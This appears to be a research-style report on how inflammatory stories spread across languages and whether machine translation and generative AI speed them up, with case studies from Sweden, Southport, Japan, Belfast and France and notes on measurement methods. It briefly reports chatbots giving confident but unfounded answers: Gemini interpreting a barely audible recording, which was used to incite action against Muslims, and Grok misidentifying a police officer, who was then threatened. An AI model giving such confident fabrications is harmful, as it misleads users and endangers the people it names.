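# Machine translation, generative AI and the spread of inflammatory stories across borders

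## How a local incident becomes a story abroad, and what cheap AI could change

An inflammatory narrative is a story, true or false, told to stir anger or fear against a group. Many begin with a local event, such as a stabbing, a riot or a rumour, and are retold in other countries and languages as evidence of a larger threat. Newspapers, emigrants and governments carried such stories abroad long before the internet, but machine translation and generative AI have since made parts of the work much cheaper. Machine translation is translation by software, today mostly by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It is much harder to establish whether these tools also make inflammatory stories spread faster or more widely, or do more harm where they arrive.

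Inflammatory stories can be true. In June 2026 riots broke out in Southampton and Belfast over two real but unrelated stabbings. *From posts to protests* (O'Connor, Manzi and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), an analysis for the think tank ISD, describes how activists presented the two attacks as proof that immigration had made the country less safe. This is an example of reframing, which means retelling an event with a different cause, culprit or meaning from the one it had where it happened. Other stories are based on a falsehood. After the Southport murders of July 2024, an X account named End Wokeness passed on an invented name for the suspect and called him an asylum seeker, according to the news site Hyphen's *Overseas X accounts that fuelled 2024 riots still targeting UK Muslims* (2025). A fact-checker can rebut the invented name, but has much less to correct when the facts are right and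 only the interpretation is slanted.

People spread such stories for different reasons. States run influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, by the propaganda researcher DiResta (2026), discusses a recent one, a network of Chinese bot accounts that X took down. Political movements spread stories openly to win support for programmes such as "remigration", the far-right term for mass deportation of non-white people. Religious campaigners do the same, and at the violent extreme, Islamic State's media arm published in more than a dozen languages. Others post for money. *Flood warning*, by the British anti-racist campaign group Hope Not Hate, describes misinformation that feeds on legitimate grievances as a growing business model. The motive affects how useful a new tool is. Someone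 paid per view gains from readers anywhere, while a state trying to sway one electorate has little use for readers elsewhere.

### The path, step by step

A story that crosses a border tends to go through most of these steps: an incident happens, people post about it, an account with readers abroad picks it up, the story is translated and reframed, a platform recommends it, and it returns to the place where the incident happened. The order varies, and a single post can cover several steps.

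AI usually plays no part in the incident itself. Generative AI can produce a picture or video of something that never happened, which once took staging or editing skill. But putting a false caption on an old photograph was already an easier method, and it still works.

Smartphones had already made it easy to post about an incident as it happened. But information is scarce in the first hours, and a chatbot can provide something that looks like expertise. O'Connor and colleagues recount that, hours after footage of the Belfast attack appeared, a far-right group published screenshots suggesting that it had given the audio to Google's chatbot Gemini and asked what the attacker was shouting. The recording was very poor, but Gemini still gave a confidently worded answer, which the group's members shared as grounds for action against the city's Muslims. Without the chatbot, they would have had to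 find someone who knew the language or make the claim without any apparent support.

Then somebody has to notice the story and judge that it will interest readers elsewhere. Bridge accounts carry material from one language community or country to another. End Wokeness and Radio Genoa, for example, are overseas accounts that pick up British incidents. This work used to take a person who followed local news in a foreign country and, often, could read its language. *Bridging Nations* (Mendelsohn, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) measured the influence of bilingual users on what others share. Of 8.0 million European Twitter users in data from 2012 to 2020, 13.6 per cent posted both in their own country's main language and in another European one. The study also compared users who posted in only one language but had a contact who posted in two with users who had no such contact, matched on traits such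 as follower count and posting rate. Those with the contact had about 16 times the odds of sharing a web domain typical of the other language, and about 4 times the odds of sharing a typical hashtag. The increase in domain sharing is smaller in absolute terms than the first figure suggests, because hardly anyone shares foreign domains to begin with. The effect was generally larger between distant countries, and it was strong for political hashtags. Matching on visible traits can't rule out other explanations, because a German with family in Turkey may both befriend bilingual users and share Turkish links without either causing the other.

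Machine translation could let someone who knows only one language do some of this work, and a program could scan local news in dozens of languages for usable incidents. These tools can't as easily build the audience that makes the account worth having.

Translating a story used to take the time of someone fluent in both languages, and states paid for that work. A Russian state media group has run a website since 2004 that translates foreign press articles into Russian. On the covert side, *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, a 2018 press release from the US Department of Justice, reports the allegation that the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg had more than 80 employees on its "translator project" in July 2016. The project targeted the US population, and its staff had to pass for Americans. A language model can now draft a translation in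 seconds, but Erdocia and Walsh (2026), in a policy report for Dublin City University, note that language models do worst in languages with little text to train on, which is most of the world's 7,000 or so. Translation errors can also change the story, and *¿En España, en Italia o en Francia?* (2026), from the Spanish fact-checking site Maldita.es, warns that X's software can even move an event to another country. Much of the traffic needs no translation. Erdocia and Walsh point out that American and British falsehoods reach Ireland with no language delay because the countries share a language.

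Reframing calls for knowledge of the new audience and its quarrels. For an operation that writes many posts, the main cost is labour, and Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out when a language model saves money. Press reports on Russian operations gave Musser hourly wages (w) and the number of posts a worker writes in an hour (L). A human-written post then costs w/L, somewhere between $0.06 and $1.91, with an expected value of $0.44. Running a model costs under 3 cents a post at 2023 prices. Most operators would still want a person to check the drafts. Let that person check a draft α times as fast as he or she could write a post, let p be the fraction of drafts that are usable, and let c be the cost of running the model for one draft. The model is cheaper when

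(w/(αL) + c) / p < w/L.

Because c is so small, the model saves money roughly when α > 1/p. If checking is four times as fast as writing, more than one draft in four must be usable. If checking is five times as fast and half the drafts are usable, a post costs about 20 cents instead of 44. Musser estimates that a highly reliable model could cut the cost of writing by up to 70 per cent. The same calculation should apply to translations, with p as the fraction that need no more than a light edit. It covers only writing, and Musser stresses that fake accounts and distribution channels may cost an operation more.

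AI saves more work on long texts. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) points out that a model can write a propaganda article in seconds, so propagandists don't have to hire people who might expose the operation. AI saves an ordinary activist less work, since reframing a stabbing can take only a one-line caption and the frames already exist. "Two-tier policing", the charge that police treat white people more harshly, became popular after the Southport riots of 2024, and activists applied it again in 2026. AI helps activists more with images. O'Connor and colleagues found AI-made posters for the Belfast protests that would once have required some graphic design skill.

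Recommendation systems determine how many people see the result. To reach more people, a poster could build a following over years, buy advertising, or run fake accounts that like and repeat one another. Amnesty International analysed the recommendation code that X has made public and found that it gives top priority to posts that drive "conversation", whatever the subject, with a further boost for paying subscribers. AI-generated replies could in principle supply some of that conversation. More directly, X now translates posts and recommends them to readers of other languages, as Mendès France (2026) explains in *La traduction par IA, nouvel eldorado des radicalités en ligne*. A post can therefore reach a foreign reader without any bridge account choosing it.

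Finally, the story returns to the town where it began, and people there read what foreigners have posted about it. Wang (2026), in *英媒：X平台成极右翼制造舆论对立的武器*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarises a Guardian analysis of posts about the Southampton and Belfast riots. Among 8,672 X accounts whose posts on the riots passed a thousand views, 45.3 per cent were in the UK and 16.8 per cent in the US, and seven of the twelve most-viewed posts came from American accounts. The Irish Times' *Most X accounts posting about Belfast unrest were based outside UK* (2026) adds that only 4.5 per cent of the posts about the Belfast violence came from the Republic of Ireland. These figures show who posted and whose posts drew views, but not whether the foreign posts influenced anyone in Belfast. Americans also didn't need translation to reach British readers. Foreign posts about an incident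 in Poland or Portugal would need translating for local readers, so cheap translation could make more difference there.

### From a button to a translated feed

Early translation tools on social media translated a post only when the reader asked. In October 2011, Facebook added a "Translate" link under posts on public pages, according to The Next Web's *Facebook pages can now be translated into any language* (2011). The link used Microsoft's Bing Translator, and the page's owner had to turn it on first. Twitter tested a similar feature in 2013, dropped it, and brought it back officially in January 2015. According to VentureBeat's *Twitter officially taps Bing to translate your tweets*, readers tapped a globe icon to see the translation below the original. Bing handled more than 40 language pairs, and Twitter warned that the results were often worse than a professional's. Such a button helps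 only readers who already see the foreign post and care enough to tap. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026), which proposes changes to platform design, assumes that most users ignore these buttons.

Translation by language model reached a mass platform on 18 January 2025, when the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, launched it. More than three million English speakers had moved to the app days earlier, when a US ban on TikTok seemed close. Sui He (2026), in *Machine Translation in the Wild*, studied the comments that followed. Of the 3,045 that voiced an opinion, 78 per cent were favourable, which probably overstates the general enthusiasm because the comments came from beneath the company's own announcements. Users liked to test the tool on slang, abbreviations and codes and seldom tried ordinary sentences, which might lead them to trust it more than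 they should. In June 2025 X began to replace Google Translate with Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. Social Media Today noted that users soon posted examples of translations that missed the point of the original.

Automatic in-feed translation shows readers foreign-language posts already translated, without their asking, and readers who want the original have to turn the feature off. X introduced it for users worldwide in spring 2026, according to Social Media Today. Previously, a bridge account or a curious reader had to decide that a foreign post was worth understanding. Now posts are translated without that decision, and a reader may not notice that a post is foreign.

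### Four claims about AI

"AI is spreading hatred across borders" can mean that people use AI to spread hatred, that AI increases the amount of hateful material produced, that it helps the material travel further or faster, or that it increases the harm done. Writers on the subject often shift from one of these claims to another, but evidence for one is weak support for the next.

AI use is the easiest thing to show. The Belfast posters show it, and an AI company can see in its own records that a propagandist asked a chatbot for translations. But those records don't show how the propagandist would have managed without the chatbot.

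If AI increases output, there are more posts, or posts in more languages, than there would have been without it. Musser's calculation is relevant, but it predicts costs rather than output. An operator who saves 70 per cent on writing might post three times as much, or post the same amount and keep the money.

Reach is how many people see a story, and speed is how soon they see it. Publishing more posts may not increase either, because the extra posts may go unread or may only draw readers away from other posts with the same message.

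Harm means a change in the world beyond the screen, such as hardened attitudes, threats or violence. Reaching new readers may not cause harm, because they may already hold the view or find it repellent. The Internet Research Agency's indictment describes hundreds of staff and hundreds of accounts, but the Department of Justice did not allege that the conduct altered the outcome of the 2016 election. Prosecutors did not need to prove such an effect, so the lack of an allegation does not show that there was none. It does show that a detailed account of activity can come without any finding about its consequences. Harm can also occur with AI playing little part. The far-right activist Tommy Robinson put his first post about the Belfast attack on X, where it drew 7 million views, and on Telegram a minute later. Any practised activist could post to both platforms that quickly by hand.

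### Three measures, and what to compare them with

Showing that a tool made a difference requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it. In *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu could estimate this well because the online marketplace eBay introduced its own translation system for certain language pairs, notably English and Spanish, at a known date. They compared the change in exports where the system applied with the change where it did not, which excludes growth that would have happened anyway, and concluded that the system had raised exports by 10.9 per cent. Sharing a post about a riot is not much like buying goods from abroad, but the same reasoning applies to the three measures below.

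Time to another language is the interval between the first post about an incident and the first post about it in a different language. If the first Polish post appears at 20:00 and the first German one at 23:00, the interval is three hours. A short interval after a new tool arrives is weak evidence of the tool's effect by itself, because bilingual users could already carry a story across in minutes. It has to be compared with intervals for similar incidents before the tool, or for language pairs that lacked it. The interval also ends at the first German post even if nobody reads it, and it misses automatic in-feed translation, which can let a German read the Polish post in German at 20:05, before any German post exists.

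The share of views from other languages is the percentage of a post's views that come from people who use a language other than the one its author wrote in. It varies with the event, since a riot that leads the world's news draws foreign readers with or without translation software. Many people also read English as a second language and don't need English posts translated. A fair test of translation's effect would follow the same accounts before and after translation is introduced, or compare readers who have it with readers who do not. Even then, a rise in foreign views may overstate how far translation spread the story, because some of those readers would have come across it anyway, retold in their own language by a bridge account.

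Frame share is the percentage of posts about an event, in a given language, that give it a particular meaning. If 1,000 Spanish posts mention an attack and 400 of them present it as proof that migrants are dangerous, the frame share is 40 per cent. Unlike a count of false claims, it includes true stories told with a hostile moral. It doesn't measure volume, so if the share fell to 20 per cent while the number of posts rose to 10,000, there would still be five times as many hostile posts. A higher frame share abroad than at home shows that the story changed as it spread, but not that software changed it, since activists reframed foreign crimes before any of these tools existed. Measuring the software's effect would require the frame share for comparable events or languages without it. That effect could go either way, because automatic translation can bring new readers a foreign activist's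 version or the local newspaper's account.

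## Case studies of incidents that spread abroad

The five incidents below took place between 2021 and 2026, as the new tools were being introduced. The Swedish campaign started before ChatGPT was released, and the unrest in Belfast, Southampton and France came after X began automatically translating posts in its feed. Researchers, reporters and officials followed these stories closely enough to show who spread them abroad and how they changed.

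### Sweden, 2021–2022

A Swedish law known by its initials, LVU, allows social services to ask a court to take a child into care against the parents' wishes. Late in 2021, videos and posts in Arabic began to claim that officials used the law to kidnap Muslim children. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which the government set up in January 2022 to counter foreign influence campaigns, called the claim disinformation. By February, demonstrators had gathered in several Swedish cities, and the foreign ministry was publicly denying the story.

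Swedish social services had taken children from Muslim families, as they had from others, and some parents filmed their distress. Confidentiality rules kept officials from giving their side of any single case, so viewers in Cairo or Baghdad heard only the parents. Religious influencers outside Sweden presented these disputes between individual families and councils as proof that the state was at war with Islam. General denials could do little to counter this, because each film showed an actual family.

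People could spread the Swedish story abroad without translation software, because Arabic is among the most widely spoken languages in Sweden and those with a grievance could address a large foreign audience directly. The story also spread before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Norway had a similar case in 2015 and 2016, when its child welfare service took five children from a Romanian-Norwegian Pentecostal family and protesters gathered in several countries. Stories of this kind can evidently cross borders and lead to street protests without generative AI.

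It is easier to establish how the campaign spread than how many people it reached, since an account's follower count includes people who never saw the videos. Its consequences are even harder to establish. Sweden's security service later linked the campaign to a higher terrorist threat, but it also cited the burning of Qurans in Sweden, and the effects of the two are difficult to separate.

### Southport, 2024

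On 29 July 2024 a Cardiff-born teenager killed three children at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, traces the speculation about the killer to Channel3Now, a pseudo-news site. That day the site published the invented name Ali Al-Shakati and described the killer as an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat in 2023. The X account End Wokeness repeated the name at 7.25pm, citing the site. Hyphen says a House of Commons committee later listed this post as a key event in its timeline of the riots. An influencer in Strasbourg spread the name to Telegram, according to Newsio's *Riots and the far right* (2024), a copy of a Sky News investigation.

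Amnesty International (2025) estimated that posts on X guessing that the attacker was a Muslim, a refugee or a foreigner drew 27 million impressions within 24 hours. GNET found that one such post, from an account with more than 400,000 followers, had 6.8 million views by 8 August. An impression is one display of a post, so one reader can account for several. Amnesty also counted more than 580 million views of Tommy Robinson's posts on all subjects in the two weeks after the attack, which makes it hard to say how much of the riots' audience depended on the false name.

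*The International Far-Right's Impact on the UK Southport Riots*, by Alliance4Europe, an organisation that works against online disinformation, covers the first three days of the riots. Of the 20 Telegram channels that did most to spread content about the riots, only six were in the UK. Accounts outside the UK wrote four of the five most-shared posts on X. Sky's investigation described much the same pattern over the same three days, using data from Ned Mendez, director of the consultancy Clash Digital. Mendez now heads research at Alliance4Europe, so the two findings probably come from the same data and don't confirm each other. Five posts is also a very small sample, and the thousands of less-shared posts could have had a quite different mix of authors.

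The foreign accounts reinterpreted the killings more than they altered the facts. Alliance4Europe found that they linked the murders to the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. Some of the material they used was genuine. Jacqui McDonald, a freelance journalist, filmed mourners at a vigil the day after the attack, and the American anti-immigration influencer Amy Mek copied the video and used it for her own audience.

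GNET cites a Guardian report that Channel3Now may have used AI to produce its news articles. Quinn and Milmo (2024), in *Far right How bots and AI are fuelling resurgence*, found that an X account called Europe Invasion shared an AI-generated image less than three hours after the attack. It showed bearded men in traditional Muslim dress outside parliament, one of them waving a knife, behind a crying child in a union flag T-shirt. By 2 August it had 900,000 views. Buarque (2026), in *The X factor*, examined posts from two X accounts and described AI-generated images feeding anti-Muslim conspiracy theories. Two accounts are too few to show how common such images were in the wider set of posts.

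None of this shows that AI made much difference. The image was vivid, but it contained no claim about the suspect, and the text rumour spread much further. AI may have mattered more in the Channel3Now article, which gave End Wokeness something that looked like a news source to cite. If a program wrote the article, AI made the rumour more credible than a post alone would have. But a person could have written the same article in a few minutes, and the site copies and rewrites other people's material, so it may well have found the name in somebody's post. Translation played little part, since the false name first spread in English among British and American accounts.

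### Japan, 2025

Translation matters more in the Japanese case, although the wording of the original announcements caused the damage. In August 2025, during a summit with African leaders in Yokohama, the Japan International Cooperation Agency named four Japanese municipalities as "hometowns" of African countries. It paired Kisarazu with Nigeria, Nagai with Tanzania, Sanjo with Ghana and Imabari with Mozambique. The scheme was meant to use exchanges of people and know-how to build on existing ties, such as those formed when towns hosted African athletes for the Tokyo Olympics.

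The label was easy to misunderstand because "hometown" means different things in Japanese and English. In Japanese, the borrowed word *hōmutaun* is familiar from sport, where it means the city where a club is based. In English, a person's hometown is the place they come from or belong to. Nigeria's presidency then wrongly announced that Japan would create a special visa category for skilled young Nigerians who wanted to live and work in Kisarazu, and a Tanzanian news site reported, also wrongly, that Japan had dedicated Nagai to Tanzania.

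Both statements soon reached Japanese readers, who took them as evidence that their government had promised towns to African immigrants and told foreigners before its own citizens. Angry calls and emails overwhelmed the four town halls. On 25 August, four days after the agency presented the scheme, the foreign ministry denied any plan to promote immigration or issue special visas, and Nigeria's government withdrew the visa claim. The protests continued, and in September the agency cancelled the scheme and conceded that the name itself had caused misunderstanding.

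English-language accounts described a Japanese exchange programme as a migration offer, and that version was then reported as news in Japan. The public was receptive because the anti-immigration party Sanseito had made large gains in the upper-house election a month earlier with the slogan "Japanese First".

Machine translation may have helped Japanese users read the Nigerian and Tanzanian texts, but the false visa claim was already in the English, and even a perfect translation would have reproduced it. A fluent translation of an official statement may also look more trustworthy than a clumsy one. Japanese journalists and bilingual users could have found the statement without machine translation, since a government had published it in English. The case shows that a mistake crossed languages twice within a few days, but not that software sped up its spread.

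### Southampton and Belfast, June 2026

In December 2025 a man murdered 18-year-old Henry Nowak in Southampton. Police believed the killer's claim that Nowak had racially abused him, and bodycam footage later showed officers handcuffing Nowak as he lay dying. Riots followed the sentencing. *UK Unrest Highlights Elon Musk’s Role in Anti-Migrant Protests* (Mayes, 2026) points out that the killer was a British-born Sikh. Activists nonetheless linked the case to migration.

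On 8 June 2026, police in Belfast arrested a Sudanese refugee at the scene of a knife attack. The New Region's *Belfast violence fuelled by anti-migrant accounts online* (2026) describes how far-right accounts in Britain and abroad seized on a 54-second clip of the attack. The following night, rioters burned homes, cars and buses in the city.

Activists used the two crimes to support different arguments. O'Connor and colleagues counted posts on X that called for remigration in the UK, and found 58,384 in May and 87,429 in the first two weeks of June. On 9 June there were 14,095, of which 82 per cent concerned Belfast. Only 5,794 such posts across the two months mentioned Nowak's murder. Activists cited it mainly as proof of "two-tier policing", and posts alleging this peaked at 35,713 on 4 June, after arrests of Southampton rioters. The totals for the two-tier policing posts are less reliable.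 For early June, the summary of the analysis gives more than 200,000, but the main text gives 87,429, which is the same figure as for remigration and so probably a copying error.

Foreign accounts were prominent among the most-liked posts. Of the ten most-liked posts that linked remigration to either attack, O'Connor and colleagues count five from abroad in one passage and six in another, including three from the US. On 9 June the most-liked post about two-tier policing came from an American account with fewer than 2,000 followers. An account that small doesn't reach a large audience through its own followers, so the post must have spread through X's recommendations or a repost by somebody better known.

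The Guardian's analysis of 9 August covers both riots. Wang reported that 45.3 per cent of the accounts were in the UK and 16.8 per cent in the US, which leaves about 38 per cent in other countries or in no identifiable place. Seven of the twelve most viewed posts were American. In one of them, which drew more than 28 million views, Elon Musk complained that the media had written endlessly about George Floyd, whom a US policeman killed in 2020, and had ignored Nowak.

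The reliability of these percentages depends on how the accounts were located. Wang attributes the locations to IP addresses, which identify internet connections, but X doesn't publish its users' IP addresses. Since November 2025, X has shown on profiles the country where it believes an account is based, and the Guardian may have used that label. The label can be wrong if users are travelling or route their connection through another country. Robinson, for example, one of the loudest British voices on both attacks, had been in Moscow early that June, according to the *Monthly Briefing* of Red Flare, a British anti-fascist research group.

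After riots in Dublin on 23 November 2023, The Irish Times' *Most ‘Ireland is full’ and ‘Irish lives matter’ online posts originate abroad* (2023) reported that X users had posted "Ireland is full" 218,000 times in a month. Accounts in Ireland wrote almost 32,000 of those posts, and accounts in the US and UK wrote about 33,000. Many of the remaining 70% or so had no usable location, so the headline's "most" holds only if those posts came from abroad about as often as the posts with known locations did.

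The Guardian's figures also count accounts, so someone who posted once has the same weight as someone who posted two hundred times, but attention was concentrated on far fewer people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X once sued, examined 92 posts about Belfast by Musk, Robinson and Rupert Lowe, the leader of the far-right party Restore Britain. RTHK (2026) reported that the three men's posts passed 115 million views, and that Musk's accounted for 64 million. The group also found 3,932 replies calling for violence against immigrants, according to Newswav's *Elon Musk accused of amplifying anti-migrant content to more than 60 million*. Posts by Musk, an American, drew only 239 of these replies (about 6 per cent), while posts by Robinson, a British activist, drew 2,685 (about two-thirds). A ranking by views therefore gives foreign accounts much more weight than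 a ranking by violent replies does.

Organisers on the ground also did a lot that counts of X posts don't measure. Michigan Public's *Why American and other far-right actors are paying attention to U.K. race* (2026) reports that on the morning after the stabbing, the Telegram account of the Ulster Youth Club, a neo-fascist group in Northern Ireland, advised people going out on the streets to leave smartphones at home and cover their tattoos. The Irish Times' *The X factor* reports that police cited online co-ordination both within Northern Ireland and from outside the island. The city also had a recent history of such violence. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Racist riots in Belfast recall the darkest days of the Troubles* (2026) quotes Patrick Corrigan of Amnesty International as saying that this was the third summer running of organised racist violence there, and that Northern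 Ireland had recorded more than 1,500 race hate crimes in a year.

Outsiders may have influenced how people understood the disorder of August 2024 more than whether it happened. VOX-Pol's *Trigger Events, Digital Amplification, and Anti-Immigration Mobilisation in the UK* cites work by CAJ, a human rights organisation in Belfast, on how accounts based elsewhere successfully promoted the misleading idea that hostility to immigration could unite people in Northern Ireland as nothing else could. The idea reappeared in 2026, when O'Connor and colleagues found AI-made cartoons that called on nationalists and loyalists to join forces against migrants.

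Users also turned to AI for facts, with worse results. After the bodycam footage came out, people asked Grok to identify the officers who had handcuffed Nowak. It named a woman who had left the force more than a year before the murder, and she told the BBC that threats of violence had forced her into hiding. Because Grok itself supplied the false name, the link between tool and harm is more direct than in the other four cases. Similar mistakes happened before generative AI, though, as when Reddit users wrongly named a student as a suspect after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Somebody also altered a still from the footage so that an officer's fingernails looked like claws, and far-right politicians and influencers in Britain and the US shared it. This resembles older kinds of photo editing, except that it can be done faster.

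Translation played little part in this case. The closest thing to a documented case of the story spreading abroad is a video in which the Brotherhood of Academists, a Russian far-right youth group, paid tribute to Nowak. Robinson reposted it on 9 June with an English caption, and Red Flare recorded the post. The story had travelled from Southampton to Moscow and come back as a sign of international solidarity, but a filmed tribute needs little translation, and Robinson could explain it in one line.

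Most of the traffic about the June riots was in English, so they give a rough idea of how far a story spreads when language is no obstacle. More than half the accounts with widely seen posts were outside the country concerned or had no known location. If automatic translation removed the language barrier entirely, a stabbing in Poland might attract a similar share of foreign accounts. The share might well be smaller, because British events interest Americans for reasons other than language, and Musk had been posting about Britain for years.

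### France, October 2026

The French case involved a language barrier, and the story was measured on both sides of it. *En octobre, plus d’une manifestation sur deux en Europe a eu lieu* (Saillofest, 2026), a brief for the French journal Le Grand Continent, reports nearly 2,700 demonstrations and riots in France in October 2026, more than half of all those recorded in Europe that month. The largest confrontations online concerned the weekend of 17 and 18 October. Protesters also marched in Italy, Belgium, Portugal and Greece, and *Les crises sociales en Europe sont-elles nées dans le sillage des manifestations* (Carbonnet, 2026) asked whether France had set them off. By the end of the month, the fact-checking site Les Surligneurs had published *Les manifestations en France ont-elles été pilotées par des acteurs étrangers ?* (Turcev, 2026), which asked whether foreigners had steered the protests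 in France.

On 21 October, Alliance4Europe's *EU Unrest Report* (2026), by Mendez and Alexis Prokopiev, found that the protests had begun in France for domestic reasons, and found no evidence that a foreign actor had started them. It did find that foreign actors became involved afterwards. According to Saillofest's summary, *Comment des acteurs étrangers ont attisé la colère autour des manifestations* (2026), they helped to amplify distorted accounts and false information before and during that weekend's protests and violence. A foreign network that repeats a slogan during a protest hasn't caused the protest and may not have increased turnout, though people often confuse amplifying a protest with causing it.

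English-language posts about the unrest between 11 and 18 October were about six times as likely to blame migrants or Islam as posts in French, the language of the country where it took place. Nearly 19 per cent of the English-language posts did so, compared with 3 per cent of the French-language ones.

The share of posts that use a given frame depends on both sampling and coding. Researchers usually sample posts with a list of search terms in each language, and these lists can collect different kinds of posts. A French list built around the date or demands of a protest will collect meeting points, complaints about the police and arguments over policy. An English list built around "France" and "riots" will collect posts from people who already see disorder. The French sample will then contain many more posts with no culprit, which lowers its frame share even if the French and English speakers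 who did name a culprit named the same one.

The results depend on how the collected posts were classified. Only three days passed between the end of the period and publication, so software probably did much of the sorting. Small error rates matter a great deal when the true share is small. If a program wrongly labelled 2 per cent of innocent posts in both languages as blaming migrants or Islam, and missed none of the genuine ones, the true share would be about 1 per cent in French and 17 per cent in English. The gap in percentage points would barely change, from 16 to about 16.3, but English posts would be 17 times as likely to blame migrants or Islam, rather than six times. The gap in points is therefore the safer figure to quote. Irony and quotation also make posts harder to classify, since a post that mocks the claim about migrants can use the same words as one that makes it.

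Even a perfect count would show only that the unrest had a different meaning in English, and would leave the cause open. Perhaps English-speaking activists rewrote the news. Perhaps the people abroad who bother to post about a French protest are mostly people who already worry about immigration. This second explanation is enough to produce the whole gap. Let f be the share of people who blame migrants, the same in both languages, and let r be how many times more likely they are to post about the unrest than everyone else. The frame share among posts is then

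fr / (fr + 1 − f).

With f at 3 per cent and r at 1, the share is 3 per cent, as in French. If f stays at 3 per cent and r rises to about 7.6, the share rises to 19 per cent, even though no opinion has changed and no translator has slanted a word. The only difference is who found the subject worth posting about. The protests were hard for Parisians to ignore whatever their politics, whereas Australians needed some reason to write about them.

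A post's language is also an imperfect guide to where it came from. People write French in Belgium, Quebec and much of Africa, and a French activist who wants foreign readers may write in English. Some of the English posts that blamed migrants may therefore have come from France.

Automatic translation complicates the matter further because people can read posts in a language other than the one they were written in. An American who reads a French post in English adds nothing to the English count. If X showed Americans a fair sample of French posts, the frame share in what they read would move towards 3 per cent, even if the share in what they wrote stayed at 19. If it showed them mainly the angriest French posts, the frame share in their feeds could rise well above that. French influencers have said that translation won them audiences abroad, and the French government answered some of the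 foreign claims online, but a count of posts by language can't measure the effect of either.

The most useful comparison would be with the French riots of June and July 2023, which followed the police killing of Nahel Merzouk, a 17-year-old in Nanterre. English-speaking activists blamed immigration then too, but X did not yet have automatic in-feed translation. Applying the same search terms and coding to posts from 2023 would show whether the 16-point gap is new. A similar gap in 2023 would suggest that foreign commentators could produce it without automatic translation. A much smaller one would leave translation as a possible cause, alongside the change in X's users and the rise of remigration as a slogan between the two crises.

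### Selecting cases by outcome

Researchers and reporters studied Southport and Belfast because the stories had already spread and people had already rioted. Cases chosen this way are useful for tracing how a story spreads. They can also show that something isn't necessary for that spread, as the Swedish campaign does for generative AI. But they can't show whether AI makes a story more likely to spread, because they leave out rumours that stayed local.

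Suppose that 10,000 local incidents attract hostile posts in a year, and that posts about 6,000 of them include AI-made pictures. Suppose also that one incident in a thousand becomes an international story, whether or not it has such pictures. Ten incidents then spread abroad, and on average six of them have AI-made pictures. A researcher who studies only those ten may conclude that AI drives the spread, even though it has no effect in this example. To detect the error, the researcher would need to know what share of the other 9,990 incidents also had AI-made pictures.

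Incidents that were feared but did not happen are rarely documented, but Belfast provides an example. After the stabbing, a warning on WhatsApp named 26 places where people feared disorder. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that most of them saw none, and that the widespread violence people had called for on social media did not happen. People in all 26 places had been exposed to news of the same stabbing, the same clip and the same posts from America. Any explanation of the riots based on those posts must also account for why most of the places stayed quiet. The difference was probably due to things that vary from street to street, such as who lived there and who was organising.

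The cases also overrepresent places that researchers watch. Four of the five happened in rich European countries, and all five drew attention from English-language media. Machine translation might make the most difference to stories that start in languages with few bilingual users abroad, but analysts are least likely to notice those stories.

Case studies may also give too much weight to AI pictures and too little to AI translation, because translation is harder to detect. A six-fingered hand on a protest poster shows that the image was made with AI, but a well-translated caption looks like any other caption, and its author has no reason to mention the tool. Researchers can correct most of these faults by starting with a large set of claims, chosen regardless of whether they spread, and counting how many cross from one language into another.

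## Large-scale studies of how claims cross languages

Archives of fact-checks are the closest thing to a record of doubtful claims that includes those that never left their country. Each entry gives the claim's date and language. For their 2023 preprint, *Lost in Translation Multilingual Misinformation & Its Evolution*, Quelle, Cheng and colleagues combined Google's public collection of fact-checks with articles copied from the websites of members of the International Fact-Checking Network. The preprint covers 251,590 fact-checks and describes the method more fully than the peer-reviewed version, *Lost in translation* (2025), which covers 264,487 in 95 languages.

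These older studies are a baseline and don't describe the present. Most of the fact-checks date from March 2020 to March 2022, before ChatGPT and four years before X began translating posts automatically. Readers then had to ask for machine translation, and few people had software that could write a fluent caption for a foreign audience.

### Matching one claim across languages

Fact-checkers rarely word the same claim identically, even in one language, so counting repeats means deciding which sentences mean the same thing. Quelle and colleagues made this decision with a language model called LaBSE, which turns a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Its developers trained it partly on translated sentences, so a sentence and its translation should get nearly the same vector.

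A video that supposedly showed a giant moon passing between Russia and Canada makes a good example. It comes from *Claim2Vec* (2026), which presents a newer model for grouping fact-checked claims. Fact-checkers described the video in several languages, including English, Portuguese and Turkish. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the English version gets (4, 1), the Portuguese (3, 2) and the Turkish (2, 3). The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

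similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the vector, √(a₁² + a₂²). For English and Portuguese the result is (12 + 2) / (√17 × √13), or 0.94. It is 0.92 for Portuguese and Turkish, and only 0.74 for English and Turkish.

Quelle and colleagues linked two fact-checks when their similarity exceeded 0.875, and treated all fact-checks joined by a chain of links as one claim. The English and Turkish versions aren't similar enough to be linked directly, but both are linked to the Portuguese version, so the study would record one claim in three languages.

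The result depends on the similarity threshold. At 0.93, the Turkish version drops out and the claim appears in two languages. At 0.95, no links remain, and the same video counts as three separate claims, each fact-checked once. At 0.8, the method starts to group unrelated claims. If a fact-check about a real eclipse over Norway had the vector (0, 1), its similarity to the Turkish version would be 0.83, and it would join the group.

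The real data are just as sensitive to the similarity threshold. In the preprint, 32.4 per cent of fact-checks had at least one match at a threshold of 0.8, about 12 per cent at 0.875 and 7.1 per cent at 0.9. The average group had 6.12 members at 0.75 and 2.52 at 0.875. Quelle and colleagues chose 0.875 because it separated the groups from one another most clearly. Human coders then drew 100 groups at random, compared the two least similar fact-checks in each, and found that in seven groups the two were about different claims. At any threshold above 0.825, more than 90 per cent of the fact-checks in a group shared the same rating, though that is a weak test of the grouping because fact-checkers rate most of what they examine as false.

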